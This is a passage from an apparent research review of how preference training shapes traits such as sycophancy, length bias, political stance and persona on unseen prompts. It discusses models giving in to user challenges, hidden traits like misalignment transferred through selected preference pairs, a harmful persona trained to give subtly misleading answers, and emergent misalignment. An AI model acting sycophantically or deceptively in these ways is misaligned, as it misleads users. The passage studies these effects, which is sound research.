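Every preference dataset covers only a small part of the prompts that users will send. A model's behavior on the rest depends on which traits training has changed, such as how honest its answers are, how readily it agrees with the user, or which side it favors on a disputed question.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when a trait becomes more common at the KL-penalized optimum. Take one prompt and a trait that each response either has or lacks. In terms of odds, their result is

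$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{trait})}{\pi^*(\text{no trait})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{trait})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{no trait})}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses with the trait, and $m_0$ is the same average over those without it. If the reference model endorses a user's mistake in 20 percent of its responses and $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, and the share rises to 33 percent. For two-source pairs, the density ratio takes the place of $e^r$.

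### When both responses share a trait

If a trait is unrelated to what the pairs reward, $m_1$ equals $m_0$ and the trait stays as common as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers political questions neutrally 70 percent of the time, while half of the chosen and half of the rejected responses are neutral. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would move the share toward 50 percent. DPO would leave it at 70 percent, unless neutrality correlates with something the pairs reward. For example, if the reference model's neutral answers are longer than its other answers and the pairs favor length, neutrality will increase too.

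Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed the stances of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify five answers to each as supporting, neutral or opposing. Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first 9 percent of training. On Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts match the training data, as 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca are supportive.

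The researchers then trained on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, where chosen and rejected responses take nearly the same stances. They used DPO, PPO and SimPO (a pairwise loss without a reference model). The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability of a neutral answer after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
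| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. Most are much smaller than the 38 points from supervised fine-tuning, but 24 points is not minimal, and neutral answers became rarer in every case. Perhaps the pairs favor direct or detailed answers, and such answers take sides more often.

The refusal experiment is a stronger counterexample, because refusals became rarer even though both responses were refusals in most of its pairs. So a trait that both responses share gets no direct signal, but it can still change as a side effect.

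### When a trait coincides with the reason for the label

Suppose annotators prefer the more honest of two responses 80 percent of the time and pay no attention to length. In 90 percent of the pairs, the more honest response also happens to be the longer one. A model predicts the preferences with a weight $a$ for being more honest and a weight $b$ for being longer. Its log-odds for the more honest response are $a+b$ if that response is longer and $a-b$ if it is shorter, so the expected loss is

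$$0.9\,\ell(a+b) + 0.1\,\ell(a-b), \qquad \ell(u) = -0.8\log\sigma(u) - 0.2\log\sigma(-u).$$

The minimum is at $a = \log 4$ and $b = 0$. With unlimited data and training, the 10 percent of pairs in which honesty and length conflict are enough to remove length from the model.

In units of the learning rate, the first gradient step raises $a$ by 0.30 and $b$ by 0.24, because length predicts the label almost as well as honesty does. The length weight keeps growing until the model closely fits the 90 percent of pairs in which length and honesty agree. The conflicting pairs then slowly bring it back down.

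| Model | Honesty weight | Length weight | Predicted preference for the honest response if longer | If shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the length weight peaks | 0.79 | 0.45 | 77% | 58% |
| After about eight times as many steps | 1.29 | 0.10 | 80% | 77% |
| At the minimum of the loss | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| If the network represents only length | none | 1.05 | 74% | 26% |

At a beta of 0.1, a length weight of 0.45 multiplies the odds of the longer of two equally honest answers by about 90. The network in the last row cannot recognize honesty at all. It would agree with 74 percent of the labels on data like the training data, where the best possible is 80 percent, but with only 20 percent on new prompts where the honest answer is always the shorter one.

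A real network probably falls between the extremes, since length is much easier to detect than honesty. The more slowly the network learns to recognize honesty, the higher the length weight climbs before it falls. If annotators always chose the more honest response, the length weight would settle near 1.1 instead of returning to zero, while the honesty weight would keep growing.

If the pairs are two-source pairs and the strong source writes longer answers than the weak one at every level of honesty, the length weight stays positive even at the minimum of the loss.

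*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO led models to write much longer summaries and dialogue responses, and linked this to responses outside the training distribution. Adding a length regularizer improved win rates by up to 20 percent after controlling for length, even though the GPT-4 judge favored long answers.

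*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length. This might happen because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If training raised the log-ratio of every chosen token by 0.01, a 300-token response would gain 3 and a 100-token response only 1. The paper's proposed correction made outputs 10 to 40 percent shorter and improved performance. A dataset in which the longer response wins exactly half the time would help separate the effect of the optimization from that of a correlation between length and the labels, because such a correlation could not then explain longer outputs.

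### Sycophancy in the labels

Sycophancy is agreement with the user's view at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for it in HH-RLHF. According to the summary of their results in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a match with the user's views was among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Agreement was part of what annotators rewarded, rather than a coincidental feature of the responses they preferred.

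Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it, can create a reward gap between the two kinds of response. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and beta is large, sycophancy increases when the log-odds in favor of agreement are positive on average across mixed pairs.

Counting wins alone cannot determine this. Suppose annotators prefer agreement 60 percent of the time in nine of ten mixed pairs, but 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. Agreement wins 54 percent of the comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so training makes it slightly rarer. At a small beta, the result can change again because $m_1$ and $m_0$ then depend mostly on the few responses with the highest rewards.

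To measure such reward gaps, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to each factual question. They generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average reward.

They then sampled several answers from an ordinary fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. They had sorted the prompts using another model's responses, so the measured gap predicted results for new responses to the same prompts, but it was not tested on new prompts.

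Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy if the people who wrote the prompts also label the responses, since they may share the misconceptions in their prompts. Having other people relabel the same pairs would test this.

### Traits that readers cannot see in the pairs

DPO can also make a model more sycophantic even when the chosen responses are no more sycophantic than the rejected ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters and published training data. Its developers created almost half of the preference pairs with the recipe of Geng and colleagues, using Qwen3-32B to write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B, about a fiftieth the size, to write the rejected ones.

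Blank and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12 percent before DPO to 32 percent after. It was 35 percent after training on only the pairs from the two Qwen models, and 0.6 percent after training on those same pairs with the labels reversed.

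Hardly any of this was visible in the data. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in in those. A language model that judged all the pairs found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9 percent of chosen responses and 6.4 percent of rejected responses. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the rejected one 89 percent of the time.

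The difference was in the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B gave in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on responses from 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in OLMo 3's rate after training.

The density-ratio theorem suggested this measure, but it cannot explain the result by itself because it applies to the prompts in the data, which included almost no such challenges. If we still apply the formula to the challenges, with a beta of 1, it predicts a rate of at least 75 percent with the original labels and at most 0.6 percent with the reversed ones. Both predictions are in the right direction, but only one is the right size.

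OLMo 3 may instead have become more sycophantic because it learned to follow instructions more closely. Several of the challenges instruct the model to correct itself, and larger models tend to follow instructions better. The larger models in this study were also often more sycophantic, so the ratio partly reflects a difference in size. Comparing two equally capable models with different rates of sycophancy would be a better test.

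Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a mechanism for hidden effects of this kind. They assume that the log-probability of response $r$ to prompt $p$ under system prompt $s$ is approximately an inner product,

$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\, \phi(s)\rangle,$$

with one vector for the prompt and response and another for the system prompt. An instruction such as "always agree with the user" then corresponds to a direction in a shared space. Every preference pair pushes the model a little way along that direction or against it, whatever the pair is about. If 10,000 pairs each push by 0.01 with random signs, the total is typically about 1, but if all of them push the same way, it is 100.

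Aden-Ali and colleagues find pairs that push a model the same way by measuring how much a system prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen response compared with the rejected one, then keeping the pairs with the highest scores. A model trained on pairs selected with an instruction to answer in Spanish answered in Spanish, though the original dataset contained no Spanish. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same method to select pairs for sycophancy or misalignment from an ordinary preference dataset. Training on these pairs with DPO strengthened the intended trait in the model that had scored them and in four unrelated models.

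For the pairs from the two Qwen models, this kind of selection made little difference. With OLMo 3's own training settings, training on the 25,000 pairs with the highest scores for sycophancy had the same effect as training on 25,000 random ones. Removing 60,000 pairs that another method had flagged did not reduce sycophancy. The signal seems to be spread over the whole dataset, as one would expect if it comes from the choice of the two models.

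Using more models and a judge weakens this signal. In half of OLMo 3's data, GPT-4.1 picked the winners from a pool of 23 models, and that half caused less than half the increase in sycophancy. Tülu 3's original preference data, which also came from a judged pool, slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in that data with ones from the two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate more than doubled.

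### Implicit and explicit reward models on new responses

The preference comparisons leave much of a model's behavior undetermined, and the network's architecture helps determine the rest. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, both trained from the same language model on the same pairs with the same loss. The explicit model applies a linear function to the hidden representation of the whole response, while the implicit one computes its reward from token probabilities.

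The theorem applies to one-token responses, with the hidden representations held fixed. For each training pair, the normalizing constant cancels in the gradient of the implicit reward, so a training step changes only the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. The scores of any two other tokens don't change, so the implicit reward cannot rank one above the other, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank them if their hidden representations resemble those of the training responses in the right way.

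In an experiment with longer responses, the researchers trained four small models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both kinds of reward model ranked these wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still right every time, but the implicit one was right only about 2 percent of the time, as it mostly preferred disagreement. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, because the two compete for the same positions in the response.

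The researchers also ran larger tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. RewardMATH, the second training set, contains mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy (%) | Implicit accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Similar responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
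| RewardMATH | Similar responses | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit model did better when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. After training on chat data, the implicit model scored 10 points higher on mathematics and code. So we can't conclude that, in general, values carry over to new situations more reliably with explicit rewards.

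Writing a good answer is harder than recognizing one, but that alone does not explain the gap. In another experiment, the task was to tell whether a list of points in a network forms a closed route that visits every point once. The implicit reward model recognized such routes with 99.3 percent accuracy but could not generate one. A policy that ranks answers poorly may also still have the right values, since it may never produce the paraphrases it misranks.

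### Values inherited from pretraining

Explicit reward models also start from a pretrained language model, and they keep some of its preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed for negative prompts about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with the words.

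The same difference appeared in the pretrained models' word probabilities. In direct comparisons of the instruction-tuned versions, the Llama models favored "Freedom" over "Love" more than the Gemma models did in all 21 combinations, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues trained reward models built on a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings, to see whether preference data would remove the difference. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Bringing the two close together took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

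Ordinary preference data rarely compare "love" with "freedom" as answers to the same question, so the theory predicts that the starting model will strongly influence the choice between them. The slow convergence is consistent with this prediction, since more pairs provide more indirect evidence about such words. But one-word answers are an unusual test, and these results don't show how large the differences would be in advice or long conversations.

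In RLHF, the starting model can affect the result twice, through the reference model and through the reward model. Suppose the reference model outputs "Freedom" twice as often as "Love", and the reward model inherits a reward gap of 0.1 in favor of "Freedom". At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy outputs "Freedom" 5.4 times as often as "Love". DPO avoids the second effect because it has no separate reward model, but the reference model's bias remains wherever the preference pairs provide no evidence against it.

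### Pairs built to differ in one value

If ordinary pairs barely change a value because both responses share it, pairs that differ in that value should change it. Bhatia and colleagues tested this with 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote both responses in each pair, one supporting a position and one opposing it, so they differed mainly in stance. When the supportive response was chosen, DPO raised the probability of support on immigration by 53 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. When the opposing response was chosen, the model moved toward opposition but did not adopt it as its main stance.

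One explanation for the difference is that preference training multiplies odds. If it multiplies the odds of a stance by 10, a share of 40 percent becomes 87 percent, but a share of 5 percent becomes only 34 percent. Bhatia and colleagues give a more complicated explanation, that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already favors the chosen response, but the weight in that gradient doesn't depend on that.

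The algorithm also mattered. On the same supportive pairs, SimPO raised support by 15 points and PPO did not raise it at all. The researchers attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, but DPO derives from an objective with the same penalty. PPO changed the model more with a smaller beta, so the penalty was probably too strong for these rewards. They report that DPO changed it less with a smaller beta, the opposite of what the formula for the optimum predicts. Those runs may have stopped long before reaching the optimum.

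In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to instill whole personalities. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately harmful one. They gave these statements to another language model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered prompts in character to produce the chosen responses. The model being trained answered the same prompts without the statements to produce the rejected responses. They then trained it on these pairs using DPO with a KL penalty and a small likelihood term for the chosen responses. Finally, they reinforced the persona with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own reflections and conversations.

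The researchers repeatedly told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had a judge guess from the answer which trait it had chosen. After training with the loving persona, models from three families ranked about 150 traits more similarly, and the average rank correlation between them rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Training also made traits opposed to a persona less common, although the written statements described only desired traits.

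In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice and the trained model continued the answer. A classifier then predicted the persona from the continuation. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the full procedure, so DPO accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it.

However, the responses in each pair differ in both persona and the model that wrote them. The three model families may have become more alike partly because they all learned to write like GLM. Using GLM to write the rejected responses too, without the persona, would remove this second difference.

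The harmful persona also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.4 to 53.9 percent. Maiya and colleagues note that the drop may be intended, because the persona's statements encourage subtly misleading answers. The benevolent personas had smaller effects, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 percent to 47.9 with a persona meant to tell hard truths, and to 47.4 with the loving one. The other two models did not show this drop with the loving persona, so the same contrast can have different side effects in different models.

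### What consistency leaves open

Consistency and efficiency concern the distribution the comparisons came from. Suppose one policy is honest on every prompt, and another is honest on the training prompts but lies on all others. If both assign the same probabilities to responses on the training prompts, their losses are equal, however much data is collected from those prompts. If training produces the honest policy, the reason is the network or the way it learns.

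This objection is correct and applies to every prediction this section makes about new situations. The prediction about shared traits assumes that the network doesn't link those traits to something the pairs reward. The prediction about contrasted pairs assumes that the network represents a value in a similar way across prompts. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic under challenges that its training data hardly contained, so no one could have predicted the change from the theorem alone.

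The theory can describe the signal that the network generalizes from. It explains why reversing the labels should reverse a change caused by training, and why supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses can teach something different from DPO on the pairs. Blank and colleagues also confirmed the second point. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other contrastive methods increased it at least as much as DPO.

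Predicting how the model will behave on new prompts requires an assumption like that of Aden-Ali and colleagues, that the same direction represents a value for every prompt. If this holds, training that moves the model along that direction on the training prompts also moves it on new ones. The assumption is not part of contrastive estimation theory, but experiments can check it for a given network.

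### Telling the explanations apart

Pretraining might explain much of what happens on new prompts. MIT lecture notes on hidden effects in training data suggest that such data amplify tendencies the model already has. Some evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activations before such training to predict its scores on individual questions afterward.

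In an artificial task, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how often pretraining included the behavior that fine-tuning later taught. When pretraining included it more often, a hard version of the behavior spread more to other domains. The ratio of its strength in those domains to its strength in the domain where the model had learned it rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. An easy version spread about equally in every case.

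Training dynamics are another candidate. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) kept the content of the bad examples and changed only the format of the prompts, which greatly affected how far the misbehavior spread. None of these three studies used preference pairs, but a LessWrong post, *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, used DPO on pairs selected with the method of Aden-Ali and colleagues. The hidden trait transferred more strongly when training could change the weights in more independent directions. The content of the pairs cannot explain that difference, which depends on how the model trains.

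Reversing the labels is one way to separate these explanations. If training only amplified a latent tendency, both sets of labels should shift the model in the same direction. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, they shifted it in opposite directions, which supports the contrastive account. But the effects differed in size, with the log-odds of giving in rising by 1.4 under the original labels and falling by 3.1 under the reversed ones. The starting model or the course of training could explain the difference.

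Training several base models on the same pairs would show how much pretraining contributes. If the pairs determine the outcome, a trait's log-odds should change by a similar amount in every model. If pretraining determines it, the changes should differ between model families, and activations measured before training should predict them. The evidence so far is mixed. Selected pairs changed unrelated models in the same direction, but in experiments that Anthropic describes, training on number sequences did not reliably transfer a preference for an animal between models with different bases.

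A developer can use saved checkpoints to study the role of training dynamics. In the example with honesty and length, reliance on length rises and then falls when a judge's labels depend only on honesty. When the pairs come from two sources that differ in length at every level of honesty, reliance on length never falls to zero. A developer could train separately on each kind of data, with a steady supply of new prompts, and test each checkpoint on questions whose honest answer is short. If reliance on length fades with the judged pairs but persists with the two-source pairs, the loss determines where training ends, and the dynamics determine how long the model relies on length before then. If it persists with both, the network probably cannot represent honesty well enough to use it.
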